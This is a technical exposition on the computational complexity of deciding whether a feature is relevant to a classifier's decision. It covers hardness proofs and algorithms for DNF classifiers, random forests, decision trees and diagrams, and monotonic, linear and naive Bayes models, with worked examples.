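A set of clauses is unsatisfiable if no truth assignment makes all of them true. An unsatisfiable subset is minimal if removing any one of its clauses makes the rest satisfiable. For example, the clauses "x", "not x" and "z" are unsatisfiable together, but their only minimal unsatisfiable subset consists of "x" and "not x", because these two contradict each other without "z".

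In *Redundancy in Logic I*, Liberatore (2005) studied which clauses of a set occur in some, and which in all, of its subsets that are equivalent to the whole set and contain no redundant clauses. When the whole set is unsatisfiable, these are its minimal unsatisfiable subsets. A clause occurs in all of them exactly when the other clauses do not imply it, and deciding this is NP-complete. Deciding whether it occurs in at least one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Liberatore finds this gap somewhat surprising because the two definitions look so similar, and asking for one subset might even seem easier than asking about all of them.

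The proof translates questions of the form "is there a choice of x₁, …, xₖ such that every choice of the y variables makes at least one clause of Γ false?", where Γ is a set of clauses. It builds a new set from these parts:

- the clauses "xᵢ" and "not xᵢ" for each i;
- a clause consisting of a new variable w;
- the clause "if w, then γ" for each clause γ of Γ.

The clauses "xᵢ" and "not xᵢ" contradict each other on their own, so a minimal unsatisfiable subset that contains w can include at most one clause of each pair. This amounts to choosing truth values for the x variables. Since w is true, the clauses of Γ apply, and the subset is unsatisfiable only if they cannot all be true under the chosen values. So w occurs in some minimal unsatisfiable subset exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

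For example, let Γ consist of "not x or not y" and "not x or y". If x is true, one of the two clauses fails whatever y is. The answer is therefore yes, so "x", "w" and the two conditional clauses form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The only other such subset consists of "x" and "not x".

### From clauses to a DNF classifier

Huang and colleagues turn an unsatisfiable set of clauses γ₁, …, γₘ into a DNF classifier by giving each clause a selector, a new feature sⱼ. Rule j accepts an input if sⱼ = 1 and γⱼ is false. Each rule is a conjunction, because a clause is false only when all its literals are false. All the selectors equal 1 in the instance being explained.

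Suppose we fix some of the selectors at 1 and leave everything else free. If the corresponding clauses are unsatisfiable together, at least one of them is false whatever values the variables take, so its rule fires and the classifier accepts. If they are satisfiable, the classifier rejects when the variables make them all true and the other selectors are 0. The minimal explanations that contain only selectors therefore match the minimal unsatisfiable subsets of the clauses.

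But the variables of the clauses are features too, and the proof, which Huang and colleagues present as a sketch, does not consider explanations that include them. The clauses "x", "not x" and "z" show what can go wrong. They give three rules:

- s₁ = 1 and x = 0;
- s₂ = 1 and x = 1;
- s₃ = 1 and z = 0.

Let z = 0 in the instance. Holding s₃ at 1 and z at 0 makes the third rule fire, so {s₃, z} is sufficient. Neither feature is sufficient alone, because when the other two selectors are 0, only the third rule can fire, and it needs both features. So {s₃, z} is a minimal explanation and s₃ is relevant. The translation gives the wrong answer for this instance because the clause for s₃ is in no minimal unsatisfiable subset.

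### A complete reduction

The theorem is still true. The following derivation proves it by adapting Liberatore's contradictory pairs to take every feature into account.

The argument starts from a statement "∃x ∀y φ(x,y)", which means "there are truth values for x₁, …, xₖ such that φ is true for all truth values of the y variables". Here φ is in DNF, meaning it is a list of conjunctions of which at least one must hold. Deciding such statements is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The hardness depends on φ being in DNF. If φ were a conjunction of clauses, it would be true for every y exactly when each clause was true for every y, and one could check the clauses one at a time.

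The classifier has a target feature t, two features pᵢ and nᵢ for each xᵢ, and a feature for each yⱼ. Each feature is binary and equals 0 in the instance.

When t = 0, the classifier accepts an input if

- pᵢ = nᵢ = 0 for some i, or
- φ holds, reading "xᵢ" as pᵢ = 1 and "not xᵢ" as nᵢ = 1.

When t = 1, it accepts an input if

- yⱼ = 0 for some j, or
- pᵢ = nᵢ for some i.

It rejects everything else. Each condition becomes one or more conjunctions, so the classifier is a DNF classifier. With k variables in x, l in y and r conjunctions in φ, it has 3k + l + r rules, which a program can write down in polynomial time. The classifier accepts the instance because every pair is 0, 0.

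Holding nᵢ at 0 stands for making xᵢ true, and holding pᵢ at 0 stands for making it false. Holding both at 0 guarantees acceptance for either value of t, so a minimal explanation that contains t cannot contain both nᵢ and pᵢ for any i.

We have to show that t is relevant if and only if the statement is true. Suppose first that the statement is true, and let x* be truth values that make φ true for every y. Let S contain t and one feature from each pair, nᵢ if x*ᵢ is true and pᵢ if it is false.

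1. S is sufficient. With the features in S held at 0, either some pair is 0, 0, and the classifier accepts, or the free feature of every pair is 1. In the latter case the pairs represent x*, so φ holds whatever the y features are, and the classifier accepts again.
2. S∖{t} is not sufficient. Set t, all the y features and the free feature of each pair to 1. No y feature is 0 and no pair has equal values, so the classifier rejects the input.

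By the two-check lemma, t is relevant.

Suppose t is relevant, and let S be a minimal explanation that contains it. Since S∖{t} is not sufficient, the classifier rejects some input w in which every feature of S other than t is 0. In w, t must be 1, because otherwise w would agree with the instance on all of S and be accepted. The classifier rejects an input with t = 1 only if every y feature is 1 and every pair has one 0 and one 1. So S contains none of the y features, and the pairs in w represent truth values x*, with x*ᵢ true where pᵢ = 1.

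Suppose we switch t in w back to 0 and give the y features arbitrary values. The new input agrees with the instance on S, so the classifier accepts it. None of its pairs is 0, 0, so φ must hold. Since the values of the y features were arbitrary, φ is true for x* and every y, and the statement is true.

Together with the membership proof, this makes relevancy Σ₂ᵖ-complete for DNF classifiers.

### Two formulas with one x and one y

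For one x and one y, the classifier has only four features: t, p, n and y. Inputs in the text below list the features in that order. The table shows the result for two formulas.

| φ | ∃x ∀y φ | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal explanations | Is t relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x∧y) ∨ (x∧¬y) | true | {n}, {t,p,y} | {t,n}, {p,n}, {n,y} | yes |
| x∧y | false | {p}, {n} | {p,n} | no |

When x is true, the formula (x∧y) ∨ (x∧¬y) is true for both values of y. With t and n held at 0, the classifier accepts if p = 0, because the pair is 0, 0. It also accepts if p = 1, because the first conjunction holds when y = 1 and the second when y = 0. So {t,n} is sufficient. It is also a minimal explanation, because dropping t admits (1,1,0,1) and dropping n admits (0,0,1,0), and the classifier rejects both.

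The formula x∧y is false when y = 0, whatever the value of x. Holding t and n at 0 no longer guarantees acceptance, because the classifier rejects (0,1,0,0). That input differs from the instance only in p, so p is necessary. The classifier also rejects (0,0,1,0), so n is necessary too. Holding p and n at 0 guarantees acceptance, so {p,n} is the only minimal explanation and t is irrelevant to this decision. The classifier still depends on t for other inputs, since changing t from 0 to 1 turns the rejection of (0,1,0,0) into an acceptance.

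### Accepted and rejected inputs

This reduction uses an input that the classifier accepts. For inputs that a DNF classifier rejects, relevancy is in P. Getting such an input accepted requires satisfying some rule, which means changing every feature that violates it. Each rule therefore yields one candidate for a minimal contrastive set, and the minimal sets are the candidates that contain no other candidate. A feature is relevant if it occurs in one of these minimal sets.

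For the three-rule classifier and the input (0,1,0,0), feature 1 violates the rule on x₁ and x₂, features 1 and 4 violate the rule on x₁ and x₄, and features 3 and 4 violate the rule on x₃ and x₄. The candidate explanations are therefore {1}, {1,4} and {3,4}. {1,4} is not minimal because it contains {1}, which leaves {1} and {3,4}, so features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant. Finding them takes no search, although deciding relevancy for inputs the same classifier accepts is an instance of the general, hard problem.

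A bank that used a DNF classifier to approve loans could therefore quickly find which features are relevant to a refusal, but might need much more computation to find those relevant to an approval. If its rules described reasons for refusal instead, refusals would be the hard case.

### Necessity, usefulness and relevancy side by side

For DNF classifiers, the three questions about a target feature each have a different complexity, at least when features have few values. When stated in terms of inputs, the questions differ in how much search they require.

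| Question | What it asks | Difficulty for DNF classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Is t necessary for the decision on v? | Does changing t alone change the class of v? | in P |
| Is t useful? | Is there an input w whose class changes when t alone changes? | NP-complete |
| Is t relevant to the decision on v? | Is there an input w of another class such that restoring t to its value in v, and keeping all the values that w shares with v, guarantees the class of v? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

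Deciding necessity requires no search, and deciding usefulness requires a search for an input that is easy to verify. Deciding relevancy also requires a search for an input, but verifying a candidate means ruling out every way of changing the features on which it already differs from v. This verification is coNP-complete by itself.

Relevancy can be harder to decide than necessity or usefulness, even though it is weaker than necessity and stronger than usefulness. The easier tests sometimes show whether a feature is relevant, because a necessary feature is relevant and a feature that is not useful is irrelevant to every decision. The hard cases are features that the model uses somewhere but that are not necessary for the decision at hand. In both formulas above, t is useful but not necessary, yet it is relevant in one and irrelevant in the other.

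### Forests, boosted trees and neural networks

Minimal explanations depend only on which class each input gets, not on how the model computes it. So if a program can rewrite any DNF classifier as a random forest in polynomial time, relevancy is at least as hard for random forests as for DNF classifiers.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) give such a translation in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*. For a classifier with n rules, they build one tree per rule, which votes to accept if all the rule's conditions hold and to reject otherwise. They add n − 1 trees that always vote to accept. If at least one rule fires, acceptance gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes and wins. If none fires, it gets n − 1 and loses. Each rule's tree tests the conditions one after another, so it is about as large as the rule.

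The three-rule classifier becomes a forest of five trees, two of them constant. The input (1,1,0,0) satisfies one rule and gets three of the five votes, while (0,1,0,0) satisfies none and gets two. The classifier built from (x∧y) ∨ (x∧¬y) has six rules and becomes a forest of 11 trees.

Izza and Marques-Silva used the translation to prove that it is Dᵖ-complete to decide whether a given set is a minimal explanation of a forest's decision. A problem in Dᵖ combines a question in NP with one in coNP. Here the NP question is whether every smaller set fails, and the coNP question is whether the set itself is sufficient. The translation also carries the hardness of relevancy over to forests. Since relevancy for forests is in Σ₂ᵖ, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

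For random forests, relevancy is equally hard to decide whether the model accepted or rejected the input. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) points out that one can negate a forest in linear time. If the number of trees is odd, swapping the two classes at every leaf is enough. The negated forest rejects exactly the inputs that the original accepts, with the same minimal explanations, so any hard case with an accepted input can be turned into one with a rejected input.

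Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of counting votes. Each rule gets a tree that scores 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise, and one constant tree adds a score of −½. The total is positive exactly when at least one rule holds. The construction for a decision list is even simpler. Each rule leads to acceptance, and the default is rejection.

A neural network can compute the same function with one hidden layer, as long as its inputs are 0 or 1. Use one ReLU unit per rule. If the rule requires the features in A to be 1 and those in B to be 0, the unit computes

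max(0, Σ_{i∈A} xᵢ − Σ_{i∈B} xᵢ − |A| + 1).

When every condition holds, the sum over A equals |A| and the sum over B is 0, so the unit outputs 1. Each violated condition lowers the total by 1, so otherwise the output is 0. The network accepts if the outputs add up to at least 1. For the three-rule classifier the condition is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₄ − 1) + max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1) ≥ 1.

Relevancy is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer whose only weights are 1 and −1. This is consistent with Bassan and colleagues' result that irrelevance is Π₂ᵖ-complete for networks with binary inputs.

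### What completeness implies for a trained model

No method can decide relevancy in polynomial time for every forest or network unless P = NP. The problem's place above NP has further consequences unless Σ₂ᵖ equals a smaller class, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

One SAT solver call per feature is enough to find a minimal explanation of a forest's decision, but for relevancy no polynomial in the model's size bounds the number of calls needed in the worst case. A program also cannot translate the relevancy question in polynomial time into a single formula for a SAT solver to decide.

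Another consequence is that relevance is easier to verify than irrelevance. Someone who claims that a protected attribute is relevant can publish a set S, and anyone else can confirm the claim with two solver calls. There is generally no equally short proof that the attribute is irrelevant, so a sceptic may have to repeat the whole search.

These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they do not show that any particular model is hard to analyse. The forests in the proof are artificial. Almost half their trees are constant, and the target feature switches the model between two unrelated sets of rules. There is no reason to expect training on data to produce such a forest, though a trained model might contain an equally awkward pattern. The difficulty also depends on the number of features. With eight features, as in the California housing data, only 128 sets contain the target,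 so a program can check them all.

Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that large instances of computationally hard problems can't be solved, citing over two decades of experience with SAT solvers and similar tools. Results for forests support this. Recognising a minimal explanation is Dᵖ-complete for them, but Izza and Marques-Silva computed explanations for forests of realistic size, most often in a fraction of a second. On average, their method was more than ten times as fast as a leading heuristic that offers no guarantees.

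This evidence is limited, because finding one explanation requires few solver calls and deciding relevancy may require many. Experiments on relevancy itself are better evidence. Huang and colleagues tested a method that uses the two-check lemma on forests trained on public datasets. It was efficient in practice and orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose solvers for formulas of the "there is a choice such that every reply" kind. Stating the question in its natural logical form therefore does not automatically give a good method for forests.

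The difficulty in the proof comes from verifying a guessed set S. This requires checking whether S is sufficient, which is coNP-complete for DNF classifiers, forests and neural networks. If a model allows that check in polynomial time, S can be verified without an oracle, and relevancy drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP.

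## Models for which relevancy is easier: decision trees, decision diagrams, monotonic and linear models

The sufficiency check takes polynomial time for decision trees, several kinds of decision diagram, monotonic classifiers and linear models, so relevancy is in NP for these models.

Huang and colleagues proved that deciding relevancy is in NP for every model whose sufficiency check runs in polynomial time. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* notes that a single call to an NP oracle then decides relevancy.

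*ExplAIner* extends the bound to a whole language of questions about a classifier. The language has two basic tests: whether the model accepts every input that agrees with a given partial input, and whether it rejects every such input. These are the sufficiency checks for accepted and rejected instances. If a program can run both in polynomial time, every fixed question in the language amounts to a fixed number of NP questions joined by "and", "or" and "not". The number of solver calls therefore does not grow with the model. Relevancy takes one call, and "income is relevant but sex is not" takes two. (The formula printed for necessity lacks a negation, so it picks out the features that are not necessary.)

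This bound is tight for the language as a whole because some of its questions are that hard even for decision trees, but deciding relevancy for decision trees is easier.

### Decision trees

An instance in a decision tree changes class when it reaches a leaf of another class. For each such leaf, only the features whose tests the instance fails on the path there have to change, and these features form one candidate for a minimal contrastive set. Huang and colleagues proved in 2021 that discarding every candidate that contains a smaller one leaves exactly the minimal contrastive sets. The relevant features are those that occur in at least one of these sets.

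The three-rule classifier, written as a tree that tests x₁ first, has three paths to acceptance. For the rejected input (0,1,0,0) they give these candidates:

| Path to acceptance | Features whose tests fail |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | {1} |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 1 | {1,2,4} |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | {3,4} |

We discard the second candidate because it contains the first. Features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant. If we kept the second candidate, feature 2 would wrongly count as relevant too.

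*On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* presents the same three rules as a hiring example, where x₁ means a degree from a top university, x₂ an age under 24, x₃ that the applicant is male, and x₄ work experience. The classifier rejects Ella, a young woman with work experience but no such degree, whose values are (0,1,0,1). The candidates are now {1}, {1,2} and {3}, and {1,2} is dropped because it contains {1}. The only minimal explanation is {1,3}, so her sex is necessary for the rejection. Without work experience, her values would be (0,1,0,0), and her sex would be relevant but not necessary.

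A feature's position in a decision tree is a poor guide to its relevancy. A tree in Huang and colleagues' 2021 paper predicts whether a customer buys a laptop, a tablet or nothing. For a student aged 40 or over with a low income and a poor credit rating, it predicts a tablet. The five leaves of other classes give the candidates {credit rating}, {age}, {age, student} and, twice, {age, income, student}. Only the first two are minimal, because the others all contain {age}. Being a student is therefore irrelevant to this prediction, even though the root of the tree tests it.

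Let |X| be the number of features and |T| the number of nodes. There are fewer than |T| candidates, so there are fewer than |T|² pairs to compare, and each comparison takes at most about |X| steps. Finding all the relevant features takes time O(|X||T|²), where O means "up to a constant factor". With 20 features and 1,000 nodes, this is about 20 million steps. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove this bound for trees that mix categories with numerical thresholds, extending Audemard and colleagues' method for binary features.

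The method is fast because it doesn't enumerate the minimal explanations. A single decision of a tree may have billions of them, but it always has fewer minimal contrastive sets than the tree has leaves.

The argument also works for any model that accepts an input when every clause on a list holds. Getting an accepted input rejected requires breaking some clause by changing every feature that satisfies it, so each clause gives one candidate. Similarly, in the easy case of DNF classifiers, each rule gives one candidate for a rejected input.

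### Several features at once, and counts

An auditor may want to know whether sex and postcode ever occur together in one minimal explanation. Checking each feature separately does not answer this. In the three-rule example, features 3 and 4 are both relevant, but the minimal explanations are {1,3} and {1,4}, so no minimal explanation contains both features.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes decide such questions by trying every way of assigning a candidate contrastive set to each feature in the group Y. Each feature needs its own set because every feature in a minimal explanation must belong to some contrastive set that contains no other feature of the explanation. Otherwise, it could be dropped. For each assignment, the method excludes all the other members of the chosen sets and tests whether the remaining features still include a member of every candidate set. In the example, {3,4} is the only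 set available to feature 3 or feature 4, and choosing it for feature 3 excludes feature 4.

The method takes time O(|X||T|^(|Y|+1)). For a pair of features, the time grows with the cube of the tree's size, and each further feature multiplies it by |T|. The general problem, which allows groups of every size, is NP-complete, so no method solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The proof starts from the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. From such a network, one builds a second one:

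1. For each original point, add three "choice" points, one per colour, and a "checker" point joined to all three.
2. Join two choice points if they conflict, meaning that they give one original point two colours, or give the same colour to two original points that a line joins.

A cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. If a minimal cover contains a checker, it leaves out at least one of that checker's choices, because otherwise the checker would be redundant. Two omitted choices cannot conflict, since the line between them would have no end in the cover. So if a minimal cover contains every checker, the choices it omits colour the original network. Conversely, given a colouring, all the points except the chosen colours form a cover, and dropping redundant points makes it minimal. Every checker stays, because no other point in the cover is on the line to its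 chosen colour.

The last step turns covers into explanations. Each point of the second network becomes a binary feature, and the instance has the value 1 everywhere. The tree rejects one input for each line, the one in which only the two ends of that line are 0. The minimal contrastive sets are then the lines, and the minimal explanations are the minimal covers. Some minimal explanation therefore contains all the checkers exactly when a colouring exists.

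Counting the minimal explanations that contain a given feature is harder still. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that it is #P-complete for decision trees, where #P (read "sharp P") is the class of problems of counting how many short proofs an NP question has. They reduce from the #P-complete problem of counting the minimal covers of a network. The reduction adds two new points, v and w, joined only to each other. Every minimal cover of the enlarged network contains exactly one of them, so the minimal covers that contain v correspond one to one to those of the original network.

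One can decide in time O(k|X|^(k+2)|T|) whether a feature occurs in at least k minimal explanations. Even for k = 2, this grows with the fourth power of the number of features, which is about 378 billion for an image of 784 pixels. These are worst-case results, but Audemard and colleagues obtained exact counts for trees trained on handwritten digits, so counting can succeed in practice.

### Monotonic classifiers

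In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the class. If each feature has a lowest and a highest possible value, we can check whether a set S of features is sufficient for a decision with only two evaluations. We hold the features in S fixed and evaluate the model once with all the others at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. If both inputs get the same class, so does every input in between. Checking whether a feature is necessary takes the same two evaluations with only that feature free, even if it has infinitely many values.

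So relevancy is in NP. Huang and colleagues proved in 2022 that it is also NP-hard, by a reduction from SAT that the two-check lemma makes a little shorter. Start with a formula Φ made of clauses over the variables a₁, …, aₖ. The classifier has 2k + 1 binary features, numbered from 0. Feature i stands for "aᵢ is true" and feature k + i for "aᵢ is false". Let Φ′ be the formula Φ with every literal replaced by its feature, so that a clause of Φ′ holds when at least one of its features equals 1. The classifier accepts an input if

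- features i and k + i both equal 1 for some i from 1 to k, or
- feature 0 equals 1 and every clause of Φ′ holds.

Both conditions only require features to equal 1, so the classifier is monotonic. It accepts the instance in which every feature equals 1. Feature 0 is relevant to that decision if and only if Φ is satisfiable.

Suppose some assignment satisfies Φ. Let S contain feature 0 and, for each variable, the feature that matches its value. S is sufficient, because every clause of Φ′ contains a feature in S. S∖{0} is not sufficient, because if every feature outside it is 0, then no pair has two 1s and feature 0 is 0, so the classifier rejects the input. By the two-check lemma, feature 0 is relevant.

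Conversely, let S be a minimal explanation that contains feature 0. It cannot contain both i and k + i, because that pair is sufficient by itself and would make feature 0 redundant. The classifier must accept the input in which the features in S are 1 and all others are 0. No pair has two 1s in this input, so every clause of Φ′ contains a feature in S. Setting aᵢ to true exactly when feature i is in S satisfies every clause of Φ.

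For "(a or b) and (not a or b)", let features 1 and 2 stand for a and b, and features 3 and 4 for their negations. The minimal explanations are {1,3}, {2,4} and {0,2}. The last one contains feature 0 and corresponds to making b true. The unsatisfiable formula "a and not a" has features 0, 1 and 2. Its only minimal explanation is {1,2}, so feature 0 is irrelevant.

The result concerns monotonic classifiers in general, but some ways of representing them make relevancy easy. If the model is a list of rules that only require features to equal 1, like the three-rule classifier, the minimal explanations of an acceptance are the rules that fire, except any that contain another. Rejections are easy for every DNF classifier. These shortcuts don't apply to the classifier in the reduction because it includes a list of clauses, which could become exponentially longer if rewritten as rules.

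### Read-once diagrams and d-DNNF circuits

In a read-once decision diagram (FBDD), no path tests a feature twice, so each path from the root to a leaf is consistent with some input. We can therefore check whether a set S of features is sufficient by traversing the diagram from the root, following only the instance's branch at nodes that test a feature in S and both branches at all other nodes. S is sufficient if the traversal reaches no leaf of another class.

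A d-DNNF circuit (deterministic decomposable negation normal form) computes the class with AND and OR gates and negates only single features. Decomposable means that the parts feeding an AND gate share no features. Deterministic means that, for any input, at most one of the parts feeding an OR gate is true. These properties let a program count the accepted inputs in one pass by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates, with an adjustment for features that a part does not mention. When the features in S are held fixed, S is sufficient for an acceptance if the count includes every remaining input, and for a rejection if the count is zero.

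Relevancy is thus in NP for both. Huang and colleagues' 2022 paper also proves that it is NP-hard for FBDDs, by another reduction from SAT. Each occurrence of a variable in the formula gets its own feature, which keeps the diagram read-once. The root tests the target feature. One branch leads to a diagram that checks the clauses in turn and accepts if each contains a true literal. The other leads to a diagram that accepts if two features for the same variable give it opposite values. In the instance to be explained, the target feature selects the first diagram and every literal is true.

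A minimal explanation that contains the target must include a true literal from every clause. It cannot include two contradictory literals, because they would guarantee acceptance on the other branch too and make the target redundant. Such an explanation therefore describes a satisfying assignment, and every satisfying assignment yields such an explanation.

The hardness carries over to d-DNNF circuits, because one can turn any FBDD into such a circuit. Each test of a variable x becomes "x = 1 and the first branch accepts, or x = 0 and the second branch accepts".

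Bassan and colleagues write that, in decision trees, redundant features (their term for irrelevant ones) are harder to identify for one input than for all inputs. This appears to contradict the fact that both problems are in P for decision trees. However, they seem to count FBDDs as decision trees, and their hardness claim does fit FBDDs, as the result above shows.

### Ordered diagrams

Relevancy is NP-complete for ordered diagrams (OBDDs), in which all paths test the features in the same order, although Capdevielle and Cifuentes list the question as open. The proof uses a different reduction from SAT than the one for FBDDs and keeps a single order. The FBDD reduction does not produce an OBDD, because one half of its diagram tests the features clause by clause and the other variable by variable.

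The reduction takes a formula with variables a₁, …, aₖ and repeats clauses until their number is a power of two, 2ᵇ. The diagram tests the target t first, then b index bits, and then two features pᵢ and nᵢ for each variable. Every feature is 0 in the instance. As in the reduction for DNF classifiers, holding nᵢ at 0 represents setting aᵢ to true, and holding pᵢ at 0 represents setting it to false.

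- If t = 0, the index bits select one clause. The diagram accepts if that clause contains "aᵢ" with nᵢ = 0, or "not aᵢ" with pᵢ = 0, for some i.
- If t = 1, the diagram rejects if every index bit is 1 and pᵢ differs from nᵢ for every i. Otherwise it accepts.

If the clauses contain L literals in total, the diagram needs only 2ᵇ + L + b + 3k nodes besides its leaves.

Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula. Let S contain t and, for each variable, nᵢ if the variable is true and pᵢ if it is false. S is sufficient, because every clause that the index bits can select contains a literal whose feature S fixes at 0. But S∖{t} is not sufficient, because setting t, the index bits and the free feature of each pair to 1 leads to rejection. So t is relevant.

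Now suppose t is relevant, and let S be a minimal explanation that contains it. The diagram rejects some input w in which every feature of S except t is 0. In w, t must be 1, or w would agree with the instance on all of S. Every index bit in w is therefore 1, and each pair has one 0 and one 1, so S contains no index bit and at most one feature from each pair. When every feature of S is 0 and every other pair feature is 1, the diagram must accept for every setting of the index bits, so each clause contains a literal whose feature is in S. Making aᵢ true exactly when nᵢ is in S satisfies every clause.

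The same construction fails for decision trees, as it must if P ≠ NP. A diagram needs only three nodes per pair to check that pᵢ differs from nᵢ for every i, because its paths merge again after each pair. Paths in a tree cannot merge, so the tree would need a separate path for each of the 2ᵏ combinations.

Relevancy is also NP-complete for sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a class of circuits that includes OBDDs as a special case. Hardness carries over from OBDDs, and *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* shows that the problem is in NP.

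### Linear models

Suppose a bank uses a linear model that awards 6, 4, 3 and 1 points for four yes-or-no features and grants a loan to anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who has all four gets 14 points.

For an accepted input, let dᵢ be the most that the score can lose when feature i is free to change, and let the slack s be the margin by which the score exceeds the threshold. Here the losses are 6, 4, 3 and 1, and the slack is 8. Since the contributions simply add up, a set of features is sufficient exactly when the losses of all the features outside it total at most s. The target t is therefore necessary if dₜ > s. It is relevant if and only if there is a set Y of other features such that

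s − dₜ < Σ_{i∈Y} dᵢ ≤ s.

This means that the decision survives freeing Y but not freeing Y and t together.

For the feature worth 1 point to be relevant, the other losses would have to total exactly 8. The possible totals from 6, 4 and 3 are 0, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13, so the feature is irrelevant even though its weight is not zero. If the bank raises the pass mark to 7, the slack falls to 7. Losses of 4 and 3 total exactly 7, so the feature is now relevant and occurs in the minimal explanation {1,4}.

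We can reduce the subset-sum problem to relevancy by using its numbers as the losses and its required total as the slack, and adding a target feature with a loss of 1. Relevancy for linear models is therefore NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues state the equivalent result that deciding whether a feature is redundant is coNP-complete.

This hardness depends on large weights written in binary, where a 60-digit number can be around 10¹⁸. If the losses are small whole numbers, one can go through the features one at a time and record which totals up to the slack s are reachable. For 50 features and a slack of 1,000, this takes about 50,000 steps, so relevancy is easy to decide for an ordinary points-based scorecard.

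One also does not need to test every feature, because if a feature is relevant, so is every feature with a larger loss. To see why, suppose Y shows that t is relevant, and let u have a larger loss than t. If u is outside Y, then Y also shows that u is relevant. If u is in Y, replace it with t. The new total is smaller, so it is still at most s, and adding u brings it to the old total plus dₜ, which exceeds s. One can therefore sort the features by loss and find the cut-off between irrelevant and relevant ones by binary search, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 features.

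### Dummy voters

The same problem arises in weighted voting, where a coalition wins if its members' weights reach a quota. A dummy is a voter who belongs to no minimal winning coalition. If the features are voters, the losses are their weights, and the quota is the total loss minus the slack, then the sufficient sets are the winning coalitions and the irrelevant features are the dummies. In the loan example, the quota equals the pass mark because the applicant has every point.

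*Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) credits Matsui and Matsui with the proof that identifying dummies is NP-hard. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) already compares features to voters, treating the binary features of a linear model as players in a weighted voting game.

Results on voting therefore apply to relevancy. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, give a polynomial method for computing the Banzhaf index when the number of different weights is bounded. The index measures how many coalitions a voter turns from losing to winning, and it is zero exactly for dummies. So relevancy is in P for linear models with a bounded number of different losses, however large those losses are. For example, if 30 other features have three different losses, with ten features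 for each loss, only the number of features freed at each loss matters, which leaves 11³ = 1,331 cases.

Computing a feature's usefulness score, the number of inputs for which it is necessary, is also #P-hard for linear models. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) shows this by adding a voter of weight 1 to a list of whole numbers and setting the quota just above half of their total. The new voter is then decisive once for each way of choosing numbers that add up to exactly half, and counting those ways is #P-complete.

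### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier with two classes starts from the odds of one class against the other, multiplies them by a factor for each feature's value, and accepts if the result is at least 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classifier is equivalent to a linear model. Huang and colleagues' 2022 paper places relevancy in NP for naive Bayes classifiers.

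Relevancy is also NP-hard for them, by a reduction from the NP-complete subset-product problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list multiply to a given number T. For each number r in the list, the reduction creates a feature whose probabilities are chosen so that changing its value divides the odds by r. It sets the starting odds so that the instance ends up with odds of T, and it sets the target's probabilities so that changing the target divides the odds by 1 + 1/T. If the numbers for a set of freed features multiply to P, freeing those features cannot change the decision when P ≤ T. Freeing the target as well can change it only when P(1 + 1/T) > T. Because P and T are whole numbers, both conditions hold only if P = T.

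### Models with a simple structure

An NP-complete problem may still have fast methods for cases where some aspect of the model is small or simple. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if a program can solve it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the input size, k measures that aspect, and the exponent c does not grow with k. The method for groups of features in a tree does not meet this bound, because its exponent grows with the size of the group.

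Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, classify the search for minimal and smallest explanations in this way for trees, rule sets, rule lists and ensembles. They do not classify relevancy, but one of their tools, monadic second-order logic, also applies to it. This is a language for stating properties of a circuit with "there is a set of gates" and "for every set of gates". For Boolean circuits with sufficiently tree-like wiring, a program can decide any fixed property in this language efficiently. The two-check condition is such a property, since both a set of features and an assignment of values correspond to sets of gates. Relevancy is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in how far the wiring departs from a tree. But the factor f(k) can be enormous, so this does not by itself give a practical method.

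The table summarises the results for each kind of model. "P" for necessity assumes few values per feature in the last row.

| Model class | Necessity | Relevancy | Source for relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | P | P, in time O(\|X\|\|T\|²) | Huang and colleagues, 2021; Capdevielle and Cifuentes |
| OBDDs and SDDs | P | NP-complete | Reduction from SAT with index bits |
| FBDDs and d-DNNF circuits | P | NP-complete | Huang and colleagues, 2022 |
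| Monotonic classifiers | P | NP-complete | Huang and colleagues, 2022 |
| Linear models, weights in binary | P | NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues |
| Linear models, small whole-number weights | P | P | Table of reachable totals |
| Naive Bayes classifiers | P | NP-complete | Huang and colleagues, 2022, for NP; subset product for hardness |
| DNF classifiers, random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Huang and colleagues, 2021, for DNF; translations for the rest |

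## Algorithms that decide relevancy, and how fast they are

For a decision tree, comparing the paths to the other classes is enough to find every relevant feature. Most other models need a search, which researchers run with a general-purpose solver. These searches all use the two-check lemma, looking for a sufficient set S that is no longer sufficient once the target t is removed.

### Writing the question as a quantified formula

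The most direct way to decide relevancy is to write the question as a quantified Boolean formula and run a solver on it. In such a formula, each variable is labelled "there is" or "for every". The formula is true exactly when some set S containing t passes both checks. It needs "for every" as well as "there is" because the first check concerns every input that agrees with v on S.

Huang and colleagues wrote this formula for random forests in 2023. For each feature i, a variable sᵢ, called a selector, is true when i belongs to S. Other variables set the values of the features outside S. The formula contains two copies of the forest, one for each check, with variables that record each tree's vote and constraints that compare the vote counts.

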